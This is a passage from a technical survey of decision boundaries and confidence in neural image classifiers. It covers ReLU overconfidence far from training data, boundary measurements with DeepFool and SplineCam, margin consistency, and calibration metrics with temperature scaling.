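This has the same form as the two-class confidence formula, with α in place of ‖**w**₁ − **w**₂‖. Suppose the means are at −1 and 1 on a line and the variance is 1, so that α = 2. At r = 0.5 the true probability is 0.73. Halving the variance raises α to 4 and the probability to 0.88, without moving the boundary. Doubling a classifier's weights has the same effect on its confidence, but the higher confidence is correct only if the classes overlap less.

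*Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) analyzes the best possible function that training could find in this Gaussian model with unlimited data. When training uses cross-entropy, that function gives exactly the true probabilities. Its sensitivity, meaning the most the output can change per unit of movement in the input, is αp(1 − p). This peaks at α/4 on the boundary and falls off equally on both sides.

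The logit behaves differently, and its behaviour depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, the best logit is the logarithm of the odds, αr, so its sensitivity is α everywhere. Panahi and colleagues compared this with squared error, using targets of +1 and −1. The best prediction under squared error is the average target, 2p − 1, which equals tanh(αr/2). Both logits are zero on the same plane, so the two classifiers have the same boundary, but away from it they diverge. For α = 2:

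| Signed distance | True probability of class 1 | Cross-entropy logit | Its sensitivity | Squared-error logit | Its sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 2 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 6 | 2 | 0.995 | 0.01 |

The squared-error logit never exceeds 1, so putting it through the logistic function gives a confidence of at most 0.73, even where the true probability is 0.998. The correct conversion is to add 1 to the logit and halve the result. Converting a raw score to a confidence therefore requires knowing which loss produced it.

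With three classes, the sensitivity of the softmax outputs doesn't always peak on the boundary. Panahi and colleagues placed the three means at the corners of an equilateral triangle. On the boundary between two classes, both have the same probability, between 1/3 and 1/2. Sensitivity is highest on the boundary where that probability is above about 0.379. Closer to the point where all three classes tie, sensitivity is lower on the boundary than just to either side, so a search for the most sensitive inputs would miss that part of the boundary.

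Small networks trained on two-dimensional Gaussian data matched these predictions. One with four hidden units, trained on 20,000 points, had a peak sensitivity of 0.507, against a predicted 0.5, and its learned boundary was on average 0.02 from the ideal one. Ordinary training can therefore come close to the theoretical optimum when the data fit the assumptions. But photographs don't form round Gaussian clusters in pixel space, and for curved boundaries the result holds only where the true probability already follows the logistic formula.

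### Far from the training images

Even in the Gaussian model, the rise towards certainty is justified only for inputs that belong to one of the two classes, and an input far from both means may belong to neither. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks are still almost certain about such inputs in almost every direction.

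The proof takes an input **x** and multiplies all its pixel values by a growing number c. A ReLU network divides pixel space into finitely many convex pieces and is linear within each one. A convex piece contains the straight segment between any two of its points, so the straight path of c**x** can't leave a piece and return to it. Since there are finitely many pieces, the path eventually enters one that it never leaves.

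In that last piece, the logit of class k is

zₖ = c(**v**ₖ · **x**) + aₖ

where **v**ₖ and aₖ are constants. As c grows, the first term dominates. The class with the largest **v**ₖ · **x** takes the lead, and its margin over every other class grows in proportion to c. Each term in the sum from the K-class formula then shrinks to zero, and the confidence approaches 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes share the same vector **v**ₖ in any piece, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very likely to hold for a normally trained network. The phrase "almost every direction" excludes the rare inputs for which two classes tie for the largest **v**ₖ · **x**.

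The two-pixel classifier from the first section can give a wrong answer with high confidence when an image is very bright. When the total brightness s is at least 1, the logit for "one on" is 2 − s, and the logit for the other class is always 0.5. The image (1, 0) therefore has logits 1 and 0.5, and the classifier correctly answers "one on" with a confidence of 0.62. Making the image ten times brighter, to (10, 0), changes the logits to −8 and 0.5, so the classifier gives the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9998.

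Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a fixed number, so it only increases the c needed to reach a given confidence. Rejecting low-confidence images doesn't help either, because the confidence on these inputs is high.

Hein and colleagues proved the opposite result for radial basis function networks, so softmax alone does not cause high confidence far from the training data. Each logit in these networks is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training images. Far from all of those images, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the confidence approaches 1/K, where K is the number of classes.

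The growth also occurs in networks that don't use ReLU. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 small networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, to square a single number. Outside the training range, the outputs of 14 of them grew without limit in both directions. These were regression networks with one input and no normalisation, so they are only indirect evidence about image classifiers.

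Layer normalisation can stop the growth. It rescales a layer's activations for each input to a fixed average and spread, which largely cancels the effect of multiplying the input by c. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) that one such layer keeps the expected output within a fixed limit for every input. Their proof covers infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared error. They also proved that this guarantee depends on the training process, because some weights that fit the training data perfectly still produce unlimited outputs. Confidence may still be high when the logits are limited, since with two classes a margin of 10 between the logits gives a confidence of 0.99995.

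### Remedies

Hein and colleagues proposed a training method that lowers a network's confidence on noise. Half of their noise images were training images with the pixels shuffled, and the other half had random pixel values. They smoothed both kinds and stretched the contrast. The method adjusts each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, changing each pixel value by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then trains the network to be less confident on the adjusted image, alongside the usual training on labelled images.

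On CIFAR-10, the average confidence on noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the minimum for ten classes. On the highest-confidence noise images the search could find, it fell from 1.000 to 0.112. A simpler version of the method without the search left the average confidence on such images at 0.985. Test error fell from 8.87% to 8.44%.

The retrained network still consists of ReLU layers, so the theorem applies to it too. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by increasing factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. For CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1 after ordinary training and 45.3 after the new method. For CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the median was 9.9 with either method.

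Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, found a remedy that comes with a proof. They added two density models, one of the training images and one of images in general, each a mixture of Gaussians. The final confidence is a weighted average of the softmax value and 1/K, with weights that depend on the two densities at the input. If the softmax value is 0.99, there are ten classes and the general density is 100 times the training density, then the final confidence is

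(0.99 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) / (0.01 + 1) ≈ 0.11

The general model's Gaussians are wider, so its density falls more slowly with distance. Far from the training images, its density is much larger than the other model's, and the confidence provably approaches 1/K. The predicted class never changes, because the averaging preserves the order of the classes. The same formulas give an upper limit on confidence for a whole neighbourhood of a noise image, so no search within that neighbourhood can find an image with confidence above the limit.

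### The objection that pixel values have limits

The theorem about growing c assumes that pixel values can increase without limit, but images have a maximum brightness. If pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, an image that already contains a 1 can't be multiplied by anything larger than 1 and remain valid. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values each, so no two can be more than √3,072 ≈ 55 apart. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that, because of this limit, their theorem doesn't directly apply to images.

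Pearce and colleagues go further and argue that the theorem encourages a misleading idea of what it means to be far from the training data. In a two-dimensional diagram, the obvious way to move a point far from the data is to scale up its coordinates. But an image far from the training data is usually a picture of something else, with pixel values no larger than usual. Software can easily detect pixel values that are too large before the image reaches the classifier.

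The length and direction of the activation vector provide a different explanation of confidence on unfamiliar pictures. If the biases are zero, each logit is the length of the activation vector times the length of the class's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. Shortening the activation vector then always lowers the confidence, just as raising the temperature does. In the three-class collapsed arrangement, an activation at a class mean has a margin of 1.5 and a confidence of 0.69, and halving its length reduces the confidence to 0.51. Pictures without the cues that the network learned to detect tend to produce shorter activation vectors, or vectors that point between the class directions. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) likewise reports that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data.

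Limiting pixel values doesn't entirely remove the problem. Hein and colleagues also scaled up random noise and then clipped every value above 1 back to 1, which produces valid images. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to full brightness. Ordinary networks trained on four datasets had confidence above 95% on 98.7% to 99.9% of these images. Training against noise reduced that share to 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and zero for MNIST and CIFAR-100, but only to 50.2% for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The theorem can't explain the high confidence on clipped noise, because clipping takes the image off the straight path that the proof follows.

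## Measurements of the boundary in trained networks

The theorems about deep networks rest on assumptions that ordinary image classifiers don't meet, so researchers also measure the boundary in trained networks. Most of the measurements below date from 2017 to 2024 and cover convolutional networks much smaller than today's largest models, though a few cover vision transformers. In ordinary networks, the boundary is very close to most images, but only in a small share of directions.

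### Searching for the nearest boundary point

Exact methods can compute the pixel distance only for fairly small networks. Ngnawé and colleagues put the practical limit at about 100,000 activations. Faster programs prove a lower bound, a distance within which no change to the image can alter the class, but these bounds tend to be too low and are hard to obtain for large transformers. Most researchers therefore use an upper bound, the size of the smallest change a search can find that alters the class.

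Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used a search called DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced in 2016. DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear near the image, because the nearest boundary point of a linear classifier has a simple formula. Let fₖ be the score of the predicted class and fⱼ the score of a rival class. The gradient ∇f lists how fast a score changes with each pixel value. One step of the search changes the image by

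δ = (fₖ − fⱼ) / ‖∇fⱼ − ∇fₖ‖² × (∇fⱼ − ∇fₖ)

The difference of the gradients gives the direction in which the rival class's score rises fastest relative to the predicted class's score. The fraction in front makes the step just long enough for the two scores to become equal, provided the gradients stay the same along the way. DeepFool computes this step for every rival and takes the shortest. Its length is (fₖ − fⱼ) / ‖∇fⱼ − ∇fₖ‖, which is the formula for feature distance with gradients in place of weight vectors.

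The gradients usually change along the way, so DeepFool recomputes them at the new point and steps again until the class changes. Suppose the predicted class leads by 2, and the lead shrinks by 4 per unit of distance at first but only by 1 per unit after a distance of 0.25. The first step has length 2/4 = 0.5 and leaves a lead of 0.75. The second has length 0.75/1 = 0.75 and reaches the boundary at a total distance of 1.25.

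DeepFool can also overshoot the boundary. If the lead of 2 shrinks by 1 per unit up to a distance of 0.5 and by 3 per unit after that, the boundary is at a distance of 1. The first step has length 2 and passes the boundary, so DeepFool reports twice the true distance. The boundary may also be closer in a direction that was not searched.

### How the distance changes during training

Mickisch and colleagues ran DeepFool on 1,000 random images after every epoch (one pass through the training data). Their main example is a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. Before training, the images were very close to the boundary. The average distance jumped during the first epoch and then fell, steeply at first and more slowly later, while accuracy rose. Test images were about as far from the boundary as training images. A fully connected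 network trained on MNIST showed a smaller fall. Mickisch and colleagues say the same happened on CIFAR-10, but they left those measurements for a later version of the paper.

The theorem for linear classifiers predicts the opposite, but this result doesn't contradict the theorems for deep networks, which concern the normalised margin rather than pixel distance.

Mickisch and colleagues considered two explanations for the fall in distance and found evidence against both. One was overfitting, which should have raised the test error, but the distance fell even in periods when test error was falling. The other was that the network was too small to be both accurate and robust, but adversarial training kept the distance large with the same architecture.

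DeepFool gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, so some of the fall in measured distance could also come from the search working better on well-trained networks. Mickisch and colleagues recommend repeating the measurements with stronger searches and with proven lower bounds.

Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. Cross-entropy penalises errors heavily, so training pushes the boundary towards misclassified images until it passes them. Most of the images misclassified in one epoch had also been misclassified in the previous one, which fits this explanation. An image that the boundary has just passed is correctly classified but still very close to it, which lowers the average distance of the correctly classified group. Mickisch and colleagues found that this effect explains only part of the fall in that average. The network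 usually gave high confidence to both groups, despite the clear difference in their distances.

The adversarial training runs perturbed half of the images in each batch. On Fashion-MNIST, the average distance to the boundary fell later and much less than in ordinary training. On MNIST, it rose slightly and ended nearly twice as large as after ordinary training. The perturbations were limited only in how much they could change any single pixel value, but the straight-line distance to the boundary also grew. Misclassified images still moved closer to the boundary as training went on.

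Deep networks tolerate random noise fairly well, even when the nearest boundary is only a small pixel distance from the image. The boundary must therefore be close in a few directions and much farther away in most others.

### Connected regions and flat boundaries

A classifier could divide pixel space into many small, disconnected regions, each containing a few images, or into one large region per class. Fawzi and colleagues investigated which of these happens in 2017 with CaffeNet, an early convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took two images that the network assigned to the same class and looked for a path between them on which the network assigned every point to that class.

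The search used by Fawzi and colleagues first tries the straight line between the two images. If the line leaves the region, the search moves its midpoint to the nearest point it can find inside the region, then repeats this for each half of the path. They ran it on 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds: two ordinary photographs, a photograph and a picture of something else adversarially perturbed into the same class, and a photograph and random noise perturbed in the same way. The search found a path within the region for every pair.

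The straight line between two photographs stayed inside the region about 80% of the time, but random mixtures of five or more photographs usually fell outside it. The regions therefore seem to be connected but not convex. The search checks only sampled points along each path, and the pairs are a tiny sample of the region, so this evidence is not proof. In 2026, Swaminathan and Akgün reported evidence that the regions are simply connected, a stronger property which means that any loop inside a region can shrink to a point without leaving it.

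Fawzi and colleagues also measured how sharply the boundary bends. For LeNet and NiN, two small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, they found the nearest boundary point to each of 1,000 images. At these points the boundary was almost flat in the great majority of directions and strongly curved in a few.

The strongly curved directions were largely the same from image to image. The researchers derived 200 of them from 100 training images, and the boundary near new images curved in those directions too. LeNet was much more sensitive to noise along these directions than to noise perpendicular to them.

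The same directions help explain why adversarial perturbations can be so small. Projecting a random vector in 3,072 dimensions onto 200 of these directions leaves about √(200/3,072) ≈ 0.26 of its length. Fawzi and colleagues measured a fraction of 0.25 for random noise, 0.64 for adversarial perturbations of LeNet, and 0.10 for the difference between two photographs. Adversarial perturbations therefore point largely along directions in which photographs differ little. This also fits the finding that straight lines between photographs of one class seldom cross the boundary.

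### Exact slices through the boundary

The studies described so far examine the boundary at single points or along paths. Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) showed in *SplineCam* how to compute the boundary exactly on any flat two-dimensional slice of pixel space. The method works because a ReLU network divides pixel space into many pieces and is linear within each one.

SplineCam begins with a polygon on the slice. Each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line, and together these lines cut the polygon into smaller ones. Within each smaller polygon, the first layer is linear, so the units of the second layer also switch along straight lines. SplineCam cuts the polygons along these lines and repeats this for the remaining layers. In each final polygon, two classes have equal scores along a straight line. The decision boundary consists of the parts of these lines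 where no third class scores higher.

SplineCam took about seven minutes to find 1,000 pieces for VGG16, a network with 138 million parameters. SplineCam requires piecewise linear layers, so it doesn't work on standard vision transformers, which contain softmax and, usually, smooth activation functions.

Humayun and colleagues used the method to follow a five-layer convolutional network as it learned to tell Egyptian cats from tabby cats. On two slices, the boundary hardly changed between epochs 50 and 100, shifted suddenly by epoch 150, and barely moved from epoch 200 to 300. On one slice, the shift moved the boundary outside the plotted area. The boundary could therefore also have moved abruptly in places while the average distance measured by Mickisch and colleagues fell steadily, although the two studies used different networks and data.

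Because every point on the computed line lies on the boundary, SplineCam can also produce images that the network scores equally for two classes. For a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, images from the boundary between tops and trousers looked like a mixture of the two. For one trained on MNIST, some images from the boundary between 2 and 3 were clearly a 3 to a person, so the boundary was not where a person would put it.

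A slice shows the boundary exactly but covers very little of the input space. On a plane through three photographs, every point is a weighted combination of those photographs, and most don't look like anything a camera would record.

### Whether two training runs give the same boundary

Training involves randomness, so two runs could produce quite different boundaries. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues measured the difference in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022). They drew planes through 500 random triplets of CIFAR-10 training images, sampled 2,500 points on each plane and counted how often two networks assigned a point to the same class. The table shows the average agreement between runs of the same architecture, trained with stochastic gradient descent.

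| Architecture | Agreement between runs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.7% | 95.3% |
| VGG-19 | 80.9% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 82.0% |

Accuracy can't fully explain the agreement between runs. Two accurate networks must agree on most photographs, but the vision transformer was less accurate and more consistent between runs than MLP-Mixer, a network that combines information from different image patches using only fully connected layers. This transformer had only six layers and was trained on CIFAR-10 alone, so its results are weak evidence about the large pretrained transformers now in use.

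Architecture visibly affected the boundary. The convolutional networks had similar regions, whether or not they used skip connections, which let activations bypass some layers. Fully connected networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers differed from the convolutional networks and from one another. For example, on the plane through images of an airplane, a frog and a bird, the transformer and MLP-Mixer consistently produced an "automobile" region that the convolutional networks lacked.

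The training method also affected agreement. For ResNet-18, agreement was 79.8% with Adam and 87.2% with sharpness-aware minimisation, which optimises for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. A network trained to reproduce another network's outputs had a boundary more like that network's than a network trained only on the labels did.

Agreement was higher in wider convolutional networks, which have more channels per layer. Somepalli and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18 with between 1 and 64 filters in the first layers, where 64 is the standard number. In one set of runs, they replaced 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones. At a width of 4 filters, the network could not fit all the labels, and its regions were simple. At about 10, it could just fit most of them, including the wrong ones, and its regions broke into many small fragments that differed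 from run to run. Test error peaked at the same width. By a width of 20, the regions were less fragmented and the boundaries were smoother. Without wrong labels, the boundaries changed little beyond a width of 4.

All these differences concern the part of pixel space near photographs. Somepalli and colleagues found large, smooth regions with little structure on planes through images with shuffled pixels. They also proved that a network whose output changes slowly enough with its input is nearly constant over most of pixel space. Measurements at random points therefore reveal little about how a network separates real images.

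### How much boundary lies near the images

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, measured how much boundary lies in a given part of pixel space. They call this amount volume, and it is the counterpart of surface area in a space with thousands of dimensions. A more wrinkled boundary has a larger volume, so volume is a measure of complexity.

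The points within a small distance ε of a surface fill a volume of about 2ε times the surface's area. Burfitt and colleagues used this to estimate the boundary's area. They sampled 100,000 random points and measured the share from which a quick search could change the class within ε, which is roughly proportional to that area. The search moves every pixel up or down by the same amount, whichever raises the loss. When it misses a nearby boundary, the estimate is too low.

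They took this measurement around the training images and around boundary points between images of different classes. They varied the dropout rate, the probability of temporarily removing a unit in the last hidden layer during training. For each rate from 0 to 0.5, in steps of 0.1, they trained ten networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

In convolutional networks, the volume near the training images was lowest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. On MNIST, with the Adam optimiser, the volume was lowest at a dropout rate of 0.3 and accuracy was highest at about 0.4. On CIFAR-10, the volume was lowest at 0.2 to 0.3, just before accuracy levelled off. The volume between classes had no such minimum and generally increased with dropout.

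The results for fully connected networks were less consistent. On MNIST, the volume near the training images was again lowest around the most accurate setting. On Fashion-MNIST, that volume kept falling as dropout increased, and accuracy was instead highest where the volume between classes peaked. On CIFAR-10, the data were noisy, and both accuracy and volume had several small peaks and dips. Burfitt and colleagues conclude that the best accuracy occurs at a turning point of one of the two volumes. This rule is much weaker than the one for convolutional networks, because the turning point can be a maximum or a minimum of either volume.

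The convolutional results can still be consistent with the finding by Mickisch and colleagues that the boundary moves closer to the images as accuracy rises, because the studies measure different things. Pixel distance depends on the single most vulnerable direction, whereas the volume depends on how much of the boundary lies near random points around an image. A smooth boundary can be very close to an image without having much area. Mickisch and colleagues also followed one network through training, while Burfitt and colleagues compared networks with different dropout rates.

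### Whether logit margin ranks images by pixel distance

Searching for the nearest boundary point takes many passes through the network, while computing the logit margin takes one. The margin could replace the search if images with larger margins were also farther from the boundary in pixel distance. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if the two measures rank all images in the same order. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every distance below which images might be counted as vulnerable, some cut-off on the logit margin perfectly separates vulnerable images from robust ones.

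They tested 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. For each of the 10,000 test images, they estimated the pixel distance with a search called FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of image pairs that the two measures put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

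The correlation between the two measures was as high as 0.86, which means that they put about 93% of pairs in the same order. In 30 of the 32 networks, it was at least 0.68, which corresponds to 84% of pairs. The other two, both CIFAR-10 networks, had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43. Both were trained with methods designed to increase pixel distance directly, but two networks are too few to show that this caused the low correlations.

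The exceptions must arise from how the earlier layers map pixels to activations. Unequal spacing between the final layer's weight vectors doesn't explain them, since replacing logit margin with exact feature distance, which corrects for the spacing, raised the two correlations only to 0.32 and 0.45. The earlier layers preserve the ranking only if they stretch distances by about the same factor for every image. In networks with high correlations, Ngnawé and colleagues found that the distance between an image's activations and those of its nearest adversarial version was closely related to both pixel distance and logit margin, as one would expect from roughly uniform stretching.

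Even in the two exceptions, the activations contained information about pixel distance that the logit margin lacked. The researchers trained a small network on 5,000 images to estimate pixel distance from the activations. Its estimates had rank correlations with pixel distance of 0.57 and 0.62.

Using the margin to identify vulnerable images produces errors even when the correlation is high. Here, an image is vulnerable if changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 can change its class. In the 30 more consistent networks, a margin cut-off that caught 95% of vulnerable images also flagged 12% to 33% of robust ones. In the two exceptions, it flagged about 83% of robust images.

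Most of these networks were convolutional, but the study included some transformers. Three versions of XCiT, a transformer design for images, had correlations of 0.71 and 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and 0.81 on CIFAR-100, within the range of the convolutional networks. On 1,000 ImageNet images, a small vision transformer with a few convolutional layers at its input had a correlation of 0.63, while four ResNets had correlations between 0.73 and 0.78. One network is not enough to tell whether transformers are generally less consistent.

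These results don't apply to classifiers trained in the ordinary way. In such a network, a search can usually change the predicted class of every test image within the 8/255 limit, so there is no robust group to identify with the logit margin. One could still rank the images by their tiny distances from the boundary, but the ranking would have little practical use.

Neural collapse could also weaken the relationship in adversarially trained networks. If all the images of a class had identical activations, they would have identical logit margins, whatever their pixel distances from the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that collapse is never complete in practice, and the remaining differences between activations carry the information about distance.

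### What margins predict about accuracy on new images

For simpler classifiers such as support vector machines, researchers have long associated a large margin with good accuracy on new images. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, found that large margins in deep networks were often only weakly related to test performance. This fits the results of Mickisch and colleagues, in which pixel distance fell while test accuracy rose.

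The test used the Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning benchmark, which contains groups of trained networks that differ in their design and training settings. A measure scores well if it predicts which networks in a group do best on new images, using only the networks and their training data. Earlier work had found that distances measured in the hidden layers were useful for this, but had not established the same for pixel distance.

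Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, found that pixel distance becomes a good predictor of test performance if the search for the boundary may change an image only in certain directions. They used the directions in which the training images vary most, called principal components, and named the resulting distance the constrained margin. On the benchmark, constrained margins generally predicted test performance better than ordinary pixel distance or distances in the hidden layers.

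The measurements by Fawzi and colleagues suggest why the constraint helps. The shortest path to the boundary runs largely along directions in which photographs differ little from one another. A new photograph is unlikely to differ from the training images in those directions, so the distance to the boundary along them matters to an attacker but has little effect on ordinary accuracy. The constrained margin measures the distance in directions in which new photographs are likely to differ from the training images.

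Mouton studied fully connected networks and convolutional networks with 2 to 12 layers, all trained on small images. He excluded larger designs such as ResNet because of the computation they require, so the thesis doesn't show whether constrained margins work as well for them.

Yao (2022), in *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component*, found another possible predictor in the state of a network shortly before the end of training. Yao plotted the activations of a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10 along their two main directions of variation. By the end of training, the network separated cats from dogs cleanly, even though it confused these two classes most often on test images. Earlier, at 99.87% training accuracy, many cats were still on the dog side of the plot, and no other class overlapped with cats as much. Late in training, the plots also showed complicated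 boundaries, which then disappeared. Since the boundary between two classes in the full feature space is always flat, those shapes must come from reducing 512 activations to two dimensions.

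## Checks of stated confidence against how often classifiers are right

To check whether a network's confidence is justified, researchers compare it with the network's accuracy on labelled images that were not used in training. Measurements of the decision boundary don't test this, because they show only how easily the class assigned to an image changes. The convolutional networks of 2017 were overconfident, while several leading networks of the early 2020s are underconfident.

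### Calibration, reliability diagrams and ECE

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p

for every p between 0 and 1. A stricter definition covers the softmax values of all classes, not only the highest, but most studies check only the highest.

Good calibration doesn't imply good accuracy. A classifier that guesses at random among ten equally common classes, always with a confidence of 0.1, is perfectly calibrated but right only 10% of the time.

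Few images get exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many images each bin contains, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few images.

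Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of images in each bin:

ECE = Σ (images in bin / all images) × |accuracy of bin − average confidence of bin|

Here is an invented set of 20 predictions in three bins:

| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of images × gap |
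|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 4 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 6 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 10 | 0.90 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.12. With a single bin for all 20 predictions, the average confidence would be 0.69, the accuracy 0.65 and the ECE only 0.04, because underconfidence in the lowest bin would partly cancel overconfidence in the other two.

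Very narrow bins cause the opposite error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives every image a confidence of about 0.8, and each bin holds one image. The gap is 0.2 for the 80% of images it gets right and 0.8 for the rest, so the ECE is 0.32 instead of zero. With a confidence and accuracy of 0.95, the same calculation gives 0.095, so this error is smaller for more accurate classifiers. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues compared a group of ResNets and found that the more accurate ones looked either better or worse calibrated, depending on the number of bins. They used 100 bins with equal numbers of images, while Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, so small differences between the two studies' figures mean little.

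The Brier score needs no bins. It is the squared difference between each softmax value and its target value, summed over the classes and averaged over the images. It reflects accuracy as well as calibration, so a low score alone doesn't show that confidence matches accuracy.

### Overconfident networks in 2017

A 2005 study found the neural networks of its time well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues were surprised to find newer networks less well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer ResNet had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence had risen more than its accuracy. Most of the networks they tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%, including two trained on ImageNet, at 5.5% and 6.3%. A network trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, had an ECE of only 0.4%, but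 it also made very few errors.

Guo and colleagues varied four aspects of network design that had changed. Expected calibration error increased with the number of layers and with the number of filters per layer, even as classification error fell. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the statistics of each training batch, slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer network but made its calibration worse. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration, even past the value that gave the best accuracy. They report that these factors are associated with overconfidence, but don't claim that the factors cause it.

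Guo and colleagues explain that training keeps raising a network's confidence after it classifies all its training images correctly, as in the theorem by Soudry and colleagues. On new images, higher confidence increases the loss wherever the network is wrong. Late in the training of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues found that the loss (cross-entropy) on test images rose while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. Overfitting had made the network's confidence less reliable without making it misclassify more images.

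Overfitting may not fully explain poor calibration. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) cites theoretical work on logistic regression in which calibration doesn't steadily get worse as the number of parameters grows.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction is to divide all the logits by one number, the temperature T, before softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. At very high temperatures, the probability of each of the K classes approaches 1/K.

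Engineers fit T on a calibration set of labelled images held back from training. They keep the network's weights fixed and choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on these images. Suppose a two-class network has a logit margin of 4 on each of 100 calibration images, and therefore a confidence of 0.98, but gets only 90 of them right. Cross-entropy is lowest when the confidence is 0.9, which requires a margin of log 9 ≈ 2.2, so the best T is 4/2.2 ≈ 1.8.

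This search is easy because cross-entropy is a convex function of 1/T, so any local minimum is also a global one. Guo and colleagues needed about ten iterations, which took a fraction of a second. Mattei and Loureiro prove that there is exactly one best temperature if the network gets at least one calibration image wrong. If it gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and every confidence approaches 1. With a small calibration set, a perfect score may be luck, and the correction would then make the network more overconfident. One safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1, although this also rules out correcting an underconfident network.

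Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number. This keeps the logits in the same order, so the predicted class and the decision boundary don't change. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes a prediction.

More flexible adjustments can do worse than temperature scaling. Matrix scaling replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, it requires fitting 10,100 numbers, and Guo and colleagues had 5,000 calibration images. Matrix scaling raised the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5%, while temperature scaling lowered it to 1.3%. On ImageNet, temperature scaling lowered both networks' ECE to about 2%.

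A single temperature is still a crude correction when there are more than two classes, because images with the same confidence can have different logit margins. For example, two images in a ten-class problem might both have a confidence of 0.6, but one has a single serious rival class and a margin of 0.41, while the other has nine tied rivals and a margin of 2.60. A temperature of 0.5 raises the first confidence to 0.69 and the second to 0.95.

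In *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared ImageNet images to which a vision transformer gave similar confidence. Its predictions tended to be more underconfident for images with larger margins. The researchers therefore trained a small network to choose a temperature for each image from its margin. When they trained it with cross-entropy, the loss fell by 15% between epochs 30 and 80, but ECE rose by 8%. They replaced cross-entropy with a smoothed version of ECE, and report that the method then works with as few as 50 calibration images.

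### From overconfidence to underconfidence

Guo and colleagues' results suggested that calibration would get worse as networks became larger and more accurate. Minderer and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with newer designs and found no such trend. Vision transformers, MLP-Mixers and a family of large pretrained ResNets called BiT were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. The transformers and MLP-Mixers were still better calibrated after temperature scaling, so their advantage did not come only from a better average level of confidence.

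Within most families, larger networks had slightly higher ECE but were also more accurate. Minderer and colleagues asked whether calibration or accuracy matters more to a user who can reject low-confidence answers for a fixed penalty. They compared two vision transformers, one with an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 0.010, the other with an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017. The second had the lower total penalty at every rejection rate and error penalty they tried.

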